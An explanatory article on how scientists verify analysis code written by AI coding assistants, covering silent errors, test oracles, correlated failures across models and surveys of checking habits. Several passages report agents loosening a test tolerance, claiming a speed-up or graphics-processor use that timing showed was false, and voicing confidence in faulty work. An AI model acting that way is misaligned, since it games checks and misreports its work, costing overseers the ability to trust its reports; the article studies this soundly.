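# Whether scientists can verify code written for them by AI coding assistants

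## What it means to check scientific code, and what AI assistants changed

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes or changes computer code based on a description, usually in ordinary words, of what the code should do. Scientists use these assistants to write programs that clean data, fit statistical models and run simulations. A mistake in such a program can change a published result, so the scientist who signs the paper needs a way to know that the program is right. Before assistants arrived, that scientist had often written the program or knew the person who had.

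### A script that counts events

Much scientific programming consists of analysis scripts, which are short programs, usually written for one study, that turn data into the numbers and figures of a paper. Imagine a laboratory that wants to know whether a drug makes nerve cells more active. An electrode measures the voltage of each cell 20,000 times a second for ten minutes, which gives 12 million numbers per cell. The activity shows up as pulses about a millisecond long, on top of electrical noise. For every cell, the script works through four steps:

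1. It reads the 12 million numbers from a file.
2. It smooths the signal, replacing each number with the average of the numbers in a short window around it, so that the noise partly cancels out.
3. It counts one event each time the smoothed signal rises past a threshold.
4. It divides the count by ten minutes and writes the rate into a table.

A last line compares the treated cells with the untreated ones, and that comparison goes into the paper.

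Someone who asks whether code works may mean any of three things. The first is whether it runs. If the data file labels its column "Voltage_mV" and the script looks for "voltage", the program stops with an error message and writes no table. This is a nuisance, but it leaves no table to publish.

Another question is whether the code does what the scientist asked for. Suppose the scientist asked for a smoothing window of 5 milliseconds, which is 100 measurements at this recording speed. The code treats the 5 as a number of measurements, so it averages over only a quarter of a millisecond. If the noise in each measurement is independent, averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so the code reduces it by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 10. The remaining noise makes the signal cross the threshold more than once during a single pulse, and the script counts some pulses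 two or three times. It finishes normally and fills the table with believable rates that are too high. A mistake like this, which changes the result without stopping the program or raising a warning, is called a silent error.

Even if every line of the code is correct, the scientist may have asked for the wrong thing. Suppose the code now averages over exactly 5 milliseconds, but some cells fire in bursts, with pulses 3 milliseconds apart. Averaging blurs the pulses together, so the smoothed signal stays above the threshold between them and the script counts two pulses as one. If the drug works by making cells burst, the script undercounts pulses especially in the treated group, and an active drug may look inert.

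In software engineering, verification means checking that code correctly does what it was meant to do, and validation means checking that this was the right thing to do. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), a blog post whose author once drafted the definitions for NASA, gives the usual questions for each, "Are we building the system right?" and "Are we building the right system?" Code can pass one check and fail the other, and BSSw's *Building Trusted Scientific Software* points out that a product that does the wrong thing well is of no use. Kendall and Post compared six large scientific code projects and concluded that a project needs both verification and validation, along with quality management. Post says in *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm* that part of the problem is that it is hard to tell whether a code's result is right at all.

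The line between the two is clear when the request is precise, but requests to an AI assistant often aren't. "Smooth the signal and count the events" doesn't specify a window or a threshold, so the assistant has to choose both. *Coding with AI*, a chapter from the summer of 2025 in *Better Code, Better Science*, an online textbook co-written by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, describes asking ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, for a function that computes a multiple linear regression. The same request was made twice, in separate conversations. One answer adds an intercept, the constant that lets a fitted line cross the vertical axis at any height. The other leaves it out, which forces the line through zero unless the user's data already contain a column of ones.

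The difference can be large. For three data points where *x* is 1, 2 and 3 and *y* is 11, 12 and 13, the fitted slope is 1 with an intercept and Σ*xy*/Σ*x*² = 74/14, or about 5.3, without one. Both programs run and return a number. A comment in the faulty version mentions the column of ones, so a careful reader who knew what an intercept was for could have caught the problem. GPT-4o is an old model, but a better one would still have to guess at whatever the request left open.

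### Autocomplete, chat and agents

How much code a scientist has to read, and in what form, depends on the kind of assistant. Autocomplete, which GitHub's Copilot made popular from 2021, suggests the rest of a line or the next few lines while the scientist is writing a program. If a suggestion averages over 5 measurements instead of 5 milliseconds, the mistake appears on one line, and the scientist reading it was just thinking about the averaging window.

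In a chat, the scientist describes the task and receives a whole function or script, often with an explanation. The scientist may have to read fifty or a hundred lines at once, having written none of them. In the most basic setup, the scientist still copies the code out of the chat, runs it and sees everything it prints, including warnings.

A coding agent also runs the code it writes, reads the error messages and keeps revising until it stops. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots with tools that carry out multi-step tasks for people, inspecting files, executing commands and creating or modifying files along the way. The scientist typically gets back a set of changed files and a summary of the work, and doesn't read most of the failed attempts.

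Poldrack's chapter describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a tool that computes correlations between the columns of large tables, using the computer's graphics processor for speed. The agent wrote 21 tests, then wrote code that passed them. Along the way it loosened the numerical tolerance in one test, which Poldrack discovered by comparing the old and new test files and judged harmless. Later Poldrack asked the agent to make the tool switch to the ordinary method for small tables, where that method is faster. The agent reported that the switch worked and that all the tests passed, but the timings for small tables had not changed. Poldrack read the code and found two faults. The agent had added the column counts of two tables where it should have taken the larger count, and it had mishandled the case in which the user supplies only one table. Even after the agent fixed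 both faults, small tables ran slower than expected. The agent attributed this to extra input checks, and Poldrack accepted the explanation as reasonable.

The same chapter describes a success that involved much less reading of code. Poldrack wrote out the requirements for a tool that extracts signals from chosen regions of a brain scan, then steered the agent for a few hours. By the end of the day, Poldrack had a working program "without ever touching any Python code". The program had not worked on the first try, and Poldrack had to explore it to find what needed fixing.

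Agents now take on far larger jobs than these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's size by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model should complete half the time. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

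Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, which everyday research work often lacks, and results on everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how agents do on jobs assigned by the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none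 met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A scientist in late 2026 can therefore receive more code at once than a person could write in several days, from a tool that still often fails to finish ordinary research jobs unaided.

### Why writing the code mattered

A scientist who writes the smoothing step by hand has to decide how wide the window is, in what units, and how to handle the two ends of the recording, where the window extends past the data. These decisions may be bad, but the scientist has made them and may remember them when a rate looks odd. Scientists also learn from fixing the script, and one who has seen it count 9,000 events in a dead cell knows that the threshold matters.

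This understanding was never complete. Programmers relied heavily on answers they found on the internet, doctoral students inherited scripts from their predecessors, and few scientists have read the source code of the statistical packages they use. Still, to write a smoothing step, a scientist had to understand something about it. An assistant removes that requirement. The program it writes still uses a particular window width and a rule for handling the edges, but the scientist can run it without knowing what they are.

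The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, an essay in a neuroscience magazine, describes a shift from generating code to reading and reviewing it, and warns that assistants make it too easy to produce code one does not understand. It leaves open whether people can become good at reading code without first learning to write it. The essay's author, who was no expert on graphics processors, asked Claude Code to rewrite a popular program for the statistics of brain images so that it would run on a Mac's graphics processor. The agent soon produced a working program and claimed that it was using the graphics processor, but quick testing showed that it was not, and that it was much slower than the original. Speed is easy to measure without understanding the code, but a speed test would not have revealed a similar mistake in the calculation of a p-value.

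In OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), teams that used coding agents on eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, describe the same shift from implementation towards specifying the task and verifying the result. They reported that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors, and that checking had become the bottleneck. These are retrospective accounts, published by a company that sells one of the agents. People who maintain genomics software also probably read code better than most scientists, who would presumably find the checking harder.

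None of this shows that AI-written analysis code contains more mistakes than the code it replaces. The Transmitter's essay argues that it is often better than an average amateur programmer's code, and most scientists are amateur programmers. A scientist may well understand less of the AI's code even if it has fewer errors. Whether published results get better or worse depends on how many errors the code contains and how many of them someone catches.

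### Could scientists find the error, and do they?

To catch an error, a scientist has to check the code in a way that could reveal it, and then recognize it. The chance of catching the error is the product of the chances of these two steps. In a hypothetical example, half of all scientists check the smoothing step, and 60% of those who check it notice that the window is wrong. Only 30% of scientists then catch the mistake, although a test of their ability to recognize it would have given 60%.

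Whether scientists can find errors in code and whether they do so in practice are separate questions, and different kinds of study answer them. To measure ability, an experimenter can plant a known mistake in a script, give the script to researchers and count how many find the mistake. The result may overstate how well scientists check code in everyday work, since people tend to look harder when they know they are in an experiment. It may also understate it, since a scientist who has worked with a dataset for a year may notice an impossible firing rate that a stranger with an hour to spend would miss. Surveys and records of scientists at work show how much checking they do, but seldom how many errors they miss, because often nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

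Many of the experiments are randomized trials, which assign people by chance to conditions such as working with or without an AI assistant. Any systematic difference in the results therefore comes from the condition and not from who chose it. The results usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. A wide interval means the estimate is imprecise. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the condition may have had no effect.

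## Why scientific programs often have no known right answer to test against

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one, so someone has to know what the correct output is. Software engineers call any way of knowing this a test oracle. Finding one is easy for payroll software. If an employee earns $25 an hour, and one and a half times that beyond 40 hours, a 45-hour week pays 40 × $25 + 5 × $37.50 = $1,187.50. A clerk can work this out with a calculator, and a programmer can turn it into a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of code gives the expected output for a given input.

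Nobody can check a climate model's projection of rainfall in 2080 against a known right answer. Even in 2080, a mismatch with the observed rainfall could come from the model's physics, the emissions it assumed or a mistake in the code. Similarly, a team that invents a better way to estimate a drug's effect from patient records doesn't know the true effect. It also can't treat an older method's answer as correct, because the new method is supposed to improve on it.

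*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Programs written to find an unknown answer fit this definition, and they are common in science. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies and found that 30% reported oracle problems. Some models have no single correct answer for a given input. Because computer arithmetic rounds numbers, the tester also has to decide how close to the expected number is close enough, and a generous tolerance can hide a small fault. The review also mentions scientists who thought they needed to change their physics model and later found that the real problem was a small fault in the code.

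### Four partial substitutes

A scientist can still test a program on special cases where the right answer is known. Nobody knows how many pulses a real nerve cell produced, but a scientist can build an artificial recording with one clean pulse per second for ten minutes, on which an event-counting script must report 600 events. (Known-answer tests, the method of manufactured solutions and simulation-based calibration develop this idea much further.) This test would expose a script that counts every pulse twice, once on the way up and once on the way down, but it would miss one that averages over 5 measurements instead of 5 milliseconds, because that mistake only matters when the recording has noise.

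A second implementation can serve as what testers call a pseudo-oracle. A colleague independently writes a script for the same analysis, and the laboratory compares the two tables of rates. If one person typed the wrong threshold, the tables will probably differ, but the difference doesn't show which table is wrong. Kanewala and Bieman cite a comparison of several programs for geoscientists, all of which gave reasonable but essentially different results. Matching tables can also both be wrong. If the amplifier writes the value 999 whenever the electrode loses contact, and neither person knows this, both scripts will count each lost contact as an event.

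In some simulations, physics fixes a total even though nobody knows the details. Imagine a program that simulates heat spreading along an insulated rod, which it divides into short segments of equal size. At each time step it updates the temperature *u*ᵢ of segment *i*:

new *u*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *r*(*u*ᵢ₋₁ − 2*u*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *r* depends on how well the material conducts heat, and each end segment exchanges heat with only one neighbour. Any heat that leaves one segment enters the next, so the sum of all the temperatures must stay constant. If the programmer types *u*ᵢ instead of 2*u*ᵢ, the sum drifts and the check exposes the mistake. But if the programmer enters twice the correct value of *r*, heat spreads twice as fast while the sum stays constant, so the check passes.

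A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change when the input changes in a particular way. A tester can check it without knowing the correct output for either input. In a linear regression with an intercept, for example, adding 10 to every *y* value must leave the slope unchanged. The earlier regression program, which wrongly left out the intercept, gave a slope of about 5.3 for its three data points. With 10 added to each *y*, it gives 134/14, or about 9.6, which reveals the fault. But a program that includes the intercept but reads the wrong column of the data as *x* would still pass the test, because its slope also stays the same when *y* shifts.

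Kanewala and Bieman report that metamorphic testing revealed faults in equation solvers that tests with special values could not. But the tester has to think of the relations between inputs and outputs to check, and can overlook one that would reveal a fault. Their review covers work published before January 2013. They found no evidence that anyone used such newer techniques in practice, and no studies of how well the older substitutes for a known right answer detect subtle faults.

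Researchers have since used relations of this kind to grade AI. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 119 tasks from scientific software and checked the results with hidden tests, some of which change the scale of the data or the order of the inputs. In one task, the code must give the same energy for two descriptions of the same crystal. The best agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed all the hidden tests on fewer than half of the tasks.

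### When independent programs fail together

A coding agent will readily write tests for its code, but both can contain the same misreading of the request. Suppose a scientist asks for "a smoothing window of 5", meaning milliseconds, and the agent takes it to mean 5 measurements. The agent then writes a unit test that runs the code on a short list of numbers and checks that each output is the average of five of them. The test passes, and the agent truthfully reports this.

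*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from one interpretation fail on the same inputs. Giving the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code or explanations. Even then, two agents running on the same model may misread the request in the same way. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which concerns programs for industrial controllers, has a model write the tests first, then hides them while the model writes the code. It warns that the tests and the code can still share a misunderstanding.

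People also make the same mistakes, even when they work separately. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Some also proposed testing two programs against each other and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. Both ideas rely on the programs failing independently.

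Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and published their full paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

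Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given input is *P*₀ = ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails is *P*₁ = *P*₀ × Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that, under this formula, two or more programs would fail together on 127 of a million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

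About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer compares numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't think ambiguity in the instructions explained the shared faults.

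Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper made limited claims. It covered one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and it acknowledged that N-version programming might still be useful.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both the finding and the caveat. They gave the same specification to agents running 23 models and had each agent write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 coincident failures would have been expected in a million inputs, but the experiment produced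 429.

Many of these failures came from one geometrical mistake, which different agents made in all three languages. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05, but a circle of radius 1 contains them. Still, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A second or third version is therefore worth having, but it provides less assurance than it would if the versions failed independently.

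### How often language models share errors

Outside programming, different language models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of questions and 60% in another, at least about double the baseline rate. More accurate models made the same errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

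Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each err 10% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, both err together 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in their experiments. When they inferred each model's judgment from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the internal activity another way, mixing families slightly increased shared errors.

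Experiments with code are more informative here because judging a factual claim differs from interpreting a scientist's request. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, favouring faults that were hard to detect. They then asked the models for tests in two ways. In one, the model saw only the task description. In the other, the request followed the faulty code in the same conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

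Tests that the models wrote from the description alone, without seeing the code, detected about 25% of the faults, against 14% for tests written after the code. In both cases the tests ran more than 95% of the program's lines on average, so code coverage, which many programmers use to judge a set of tests, didn't reveal the difference. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't close the gap. Most of the five models were small or cheap, and stronger models may do better.

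Stronger agents have a similar problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, running models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests each. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of missing a mistake. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten agents and another 16% by none. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one such chain would be expected. Much of this pattern could arise because some chains are harder than others, even if the agents don't misread requests in the same way. Either way, a scientist has less reason to hope that a second agent will succeed where the first one failed.

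### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an assistant's code is correct with probability 0.8, a test catches 90% of errors, and correct code always passes. The code is then both wrong and able to pass with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the probability that code which passes is correct is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02) ≈ 0.976.

Now suppose half of all errors come from a misreading that the test shares. The test catches none of these, and still catches 90% of the others. The code is wrong and passes with probability 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, so a pass raises the probability that it is correct only to

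0.8 / (0.8 + 0.11) ≈ 0.879.

The chance that an error remains after the code passes its tests is about 12% instead of 2.4%. More tests based on the same misreading hardly help. Even if they caught every other error, that chance would fall only to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

These inputs are invented, and a 90% detection rate may be too high. Konstantinou and colleagues measured 14% for tests written after the code, although they deliberately chose faults that were hard to catch. At that rate, a pass would raise the probability that the code is correct only from 0.8 to 0.823.

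A check that doesn't depend on the assistant's reading of the request can give stronger evidence that the code is correct. Suppose the scientist plots some raw recordings with the counted events marked, and that this would reveal half of the misreadings and no other errors. If the code passes both this check and the original test, the probability that it is correct is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.01), or about 0.93. Tests that share the misreading could not raise the probability that far, however many the scientist ran.

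## How scientists who program check their code, with and without AI

A scientist can plot the counted events over a raw recording in a few minutes, but the plot can reveal mistakes only if someone makes it and examines it. Most evidence about how scientists check their code comes from asking them, and surveys on the subject long predate AI assistants.

### Habits before AI

In 2014 the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organization that promotes better research software, invited 15,000 randomly selected researchers at 15 research-intensive universities to take a short survey. *It's impossible to conduct research without software* (Hettrick, 2014) reports that 417 responded. Of these, 56% wrote their own research software, which could be as little as a few lines of code that helped produce a result for publication. Among those who wrote software, 21% had no training in it, even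 though the survey counted self-teaching as training.

Only 3% of the invited researchers replied, and those who write software were probably more likely to answer questions about it, so the true share of programmers may be lower than 56%. The share also varied by field. About nine in ten researchers funded mainly by the research councils for physics and astronomy or for the environment wrote software, compared with 31% of those funded by the National Institute for Health Research.

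*How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues, 2009) reports on a larger survey of scientists, from late 2008, with 1,972 usable responses from 40 countries. Almost all respondents (96.9%) rated informal self-study as important or very important for learning to develop software, while only 34.4% rated formal education that highly. Respondents could rate several sources, so the 96.9% may include people who had taken courses.

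The same people rated how well they understood eight topics in software engineering and how much each one mattered to their work. About 60% considered testing important or very important, but only 47% thought they understood it well, the widest gap for any topic. Wilson, a co-author of the survey, adds in *How Do Scientists Really Use Computers?* (2009) that 58% of respondents developed software alone. Professional developers usually work in teams, where a colleague may read the code before anyone relies on it. Wilson also points out that students learn from high school onward to keep test tubes clean and calibrate their equipment, but scientists know much less about how to make sure a program is correct.

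*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) asked 868 scientists who program, nearly all of them in the United States, how often they used certain programming practices. The best known was version control, the use of software that records every change to a set of files. About 65% knew of it, and 41% used it most of the time or always.

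The survey also asked about unit tests, regression tests (which check that a change has not altered results that used to be right) and system tests (which run the whole program). For each kind, fewer than half of the respondents who knew it used it regularly. About 22% of all respondents knew none of the practices on the list, which also included code review, where another person reads the code. Some respondents were recruited through online communities for research software, so the survey probably missed many casual programmers, who may test even less.

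Research software engineers, whose main job is to write software for scientists, follow such practices more often. But *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by Carver and colleagues as evidence that testing and review are far from universal even among these engineers.

Publishing code could make up for some of this by letting outsiders find mistakes, though most published code probably gets little attention from them. Nearly 80% of the 868 scientists published code at least sometimes, but only 9.5% said that scientists outside their own group reused their code most of the time or always.

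### Checks that surveys miss

Surveys that ask about unit tests can underestimate how much scientists check their code. For example, a scientist might add up the temperatures in a simulated rod to see whether any heat has been lost. That is a test of the program, but the scientist may truthfully say that they never write unit tests.

Hannay and colleagues suggest that scientists have good reason to rely on checks of this kind. Simulations often have no known right answer and only approximate the underlying equations, so odd output may come from a bug, the approximation or the scientific model. This makes the standard tests of software engineering less useful, and scientists may have turned to tests based on the mathematics of their problem instead. Many also save the output of a program they trust and compare the output of later versions with it, a method called regression testing that Hannay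 and colleagues think scientists mostly reinvented.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty cite earlier research in which carefully designed diagnostic plots served as a set of tests. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues note that other researchers have seen experienced computational scientists treat code with great suspicion without doing anything a software engineer would call testing.

The low figures for testing therefore suggest that much of the checking depends on one person noticing that something looks wrong, but they don't show that scientists publish unchecked results. A unit test can run again after every change to the code, whereas someone has to remember to look at a plot again. This difference matters more when an AI assistant can rewrite a whole script in a few seconds.

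### How quickly scientists took up the assistants

By the summer of 2025, most of the scientists in the American survey had tried programming with AI, but many used it only some of the time, and about a quarter did not use it regularly. Of the 609 users who named their main tool, 64% chose ChatGPT, and only 17 people chose Claude Code or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Among the 210 people who explained why they didn't use AI, the most common reasons were ethical objections and the worry that it would stop them from learning to program. About a fifth said that it didn't save them time, and one wrote that finding a mistake takes longer in code one hasn't written.

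Figures from other countries are scarcer. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty cite a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two large German research organizations, in which 43% used AI to write code.

Coding agents arrived later and spread unevenly. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists by Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. In the survey, 81% had tried using AI models in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used one that often, compared with 6% in public health. The share was just over a quarter among doctoral students and postdocs, and less than half of that among tenured professors. A professor who supervises a student's analysis may therefore never have used the tool that wrote the code. The survey recruited people for a study that offered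 free access to Claude, so its respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. It also counted only command-line agents.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that regular use of coding agents among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed had doubled to 40% by October 2026. It also describes a randomized trial in which 400 researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents received free access to Claude Code. Those with access were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%) and for analysis (42% against 35%).

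Access also raised the use of AI for robustness checks, from 28% to 39%. In a robustness check, a researcher repeats an analysis with different choices, such as another way of handling outliers, to see whether the conclusion holds. This can reveal that a result depends on an arbitrary decision, but it is much less likely to reveal a coding mistake that all versions of the analysis share. For example, a script that reads the wrong column as income will do so in every robustness check.

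### Fourteen interviews and three missed errors

These figures don't show how scientists decide whether to use code from an assistant. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at the University of Michigan who programmed with AI, 12 of them through a chat interface. Many had turned to it because they were working with a programming language or library they didn't know well. Some had joined a laboratory that didn't use the language they had learned, and others had inherited code from a former colleague. They used the assistant in place of the official documentation, often when they would have had trouble judging its answers.

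The most common check, which 11 of the 14 described, was to run the code and look at the output. They looked at the values in a table, for instance, or at whether it had the right number of rows and columns. Several read the code line by line. Four relied on the assistant's own explanation, including one who accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien calls this kind of check circular.

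Only two of the 14 interviewees described explicit testing. One was an engineering professor with 50 years of programming experience, who assumed all code, including their own, was wrong until tested. The other was a doctoral student whose laboratory encouraged testing, although only one of the student's projects there had a set of unit tests. Most interviewees were confident they could recognize unacceptable code.

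Ten of them also gave O'Brien logs of their conversations with an assistant. The logs contained three failed checks, though the study was not designed to find them.

The first involved a doctoral student in psychology, who asked ChatGPT to write a program that followed the signal-processing steps in the methods section of a paper. The program had to make all the values in a signal positive, smooth the signal with a window of a given length, and merge events that came too close together. ChatGPT produced about 40 lines of code that ran. But the smoothing window was twice the correct length, and the program never merged any events, although it contained a block of code with a comment about merging close bursts. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

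Someone who runs the code and looks at the output could easily miss these two faults. A longer window can blur two neighbouring events into one, while the missing step can leave a single burst counted as several, so the errors may partly cancel out in the total, and the listed times would still be believable. A quick read of the code might not help either, because the comment describes the missing step as the student requested it. A better check would have been to run the program on an artificial signal with two pulses just close enough to merge, which it should report as one event but would probably report as two.

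In another case, a social science research staff member had taken over a script of more than 1,000 lines from a former employee, which collected data from participants through their web browsers. The researcher had a year of programming experience and had been unable to read the code when starting the job. The researcher pasted the whole script into ChatGPT, then pasted in two alternative blocks of code for checking that participants were paying attention, and asked which to use. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and better error handling, and that version appeared in the script from then on.

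But the two blocks did different things. One told participants to turn up the volume and try again. The other only told them to try again, and gave them up to two more attempts before the program moved on. The choice of block could affect who passes the check, and so whose answers end up in the data. Both blocks may have worked as their programmer intended, so either could have passed a test. The researcher needed to decide which procedure suited the study, which is a question of validation, but the answer they got was about programming style.

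In the third case, a postdoctoral researcher in the life sciences gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of code that controlled data collection from a camera, and asked it to add a feature. ChatGPT returned a version without the instructions that turned the cameras on. The researcher discovered this the next day, after losing a night of data, and stopped giving ChatGPT all the code at once. In other logs from about the same time, ChatGPT had already removed lines from this person's code unexpectedly. Comparing the old file with the new one, which version control makes easy, would have shown the missing instructions.

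In all three cases the researcher was using ChatGPT on at least 40 lines of code and had made a request that was ambiguous or combined several steps. O'Brien thinks such failures are probably not rare, since three turned up in a small collection of logs that nobody had searched for this purpose. But the logs can't give an error rate, because the interviewees chose which conversations to share and O'Brien did not count how much correct code they had accepted. The conversations also took place in or before 2024, with much weaker models than those of late 2026.

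Earlier studies have found mixed results on how well a quick look at the output works. O'Brien describes one in which professional analysts caught faults in AI-written analyses by glancing at a table's shape and column names. In another, a spreadsheet user accepted a table of incorrect summary statistics because it had the right shape. A glance works well for errors that change the shape of the output, such as a merge that duplicates rows, but it won't reveal an average taken over the wrong group.

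### Why accepting more code can feel productive

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues asked the AI users among their 868 survey respondents to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements about how productive the tools made them. The statements included "I complete programming tasks faster when using this tool" and one about whether the tool led to better code. Each user's perceived productivity score is the average of the nine ratings, and the mean score was 3.9. The survey did not record how long tasks took or whether the code was right, so the score reflects only users' impressions.

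The best single predictor of this score was the number of lines of AI-written code people typically accepted at once. The correlation was a modest 0.31, meaning that about 9.6% of the variation in scores was associated with the number of lines. One of the nine statements was about producing more lines of code, which might have created the link by itself, but the correlation fell only to 0.28 when O'Brien and colleagues left that statement out.

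They suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate and not by how well they have checked it. Someone who accepts 100 lines at once sees the progress immediately, while the effects of a silent error appear later or go unnoticed. But the relationship could also run the other way, since people whose tools work well have good reason to accept more code. Some respondents also wrote that they generate a long draft and then change much of it, so accepting many lines doesn't always mean accepting them unread.

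Scientists with less programming experience felt more productive with AI, as did those who made less use of version control, testing and review. These two factors interacted, which means that the effect of one depended on the other. In the fitted model, *D* is a score for how often a person uses such practices, and *L* is the base-10 logarithm of years of programming plus one:

perceived productivity = 4.450 − 0.217*D* − 0.554*L* + 0.207*DL*

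When *L* rises by 1, the predicted score therefore changes by −0.554 + 0.207*D*. Going from 1 year of programming to 19 years raises *L* by 1, since log₁₀ 20 − log₁₀ 2 = 1. For someone with a practice score of 1.23, the average among life scientists in the survey, the model predicts that perceived productivity falls by 0.30 points. With a practice score of 2.49, the average in computer and information science, the predicted fall is 0.04 points.

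So the link between experience and lower enthusiasm for the tools appeared mainly among scientists who did little formal testing or review. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests and reviewers expose problems in code even to beginners, while scientists without them have to rely on the skepticism that comes with experience. Beginners may also feel more productive because AI really does help them more. The survey didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate these explanations, and the model accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores.

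### What 506 researchers did with one piece of code

The same survey asked AI users to describe one real task from their research programming, how they had used the tool for it, and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed the 527 written accounts, of which 506 were clear enough to classify. They counted a check only if the person mentioned it. They classified "I tested it" as running the code, because few scientists use "test" to mean an automated test.

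| Check mentioned | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output (other than plots) | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of the field or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
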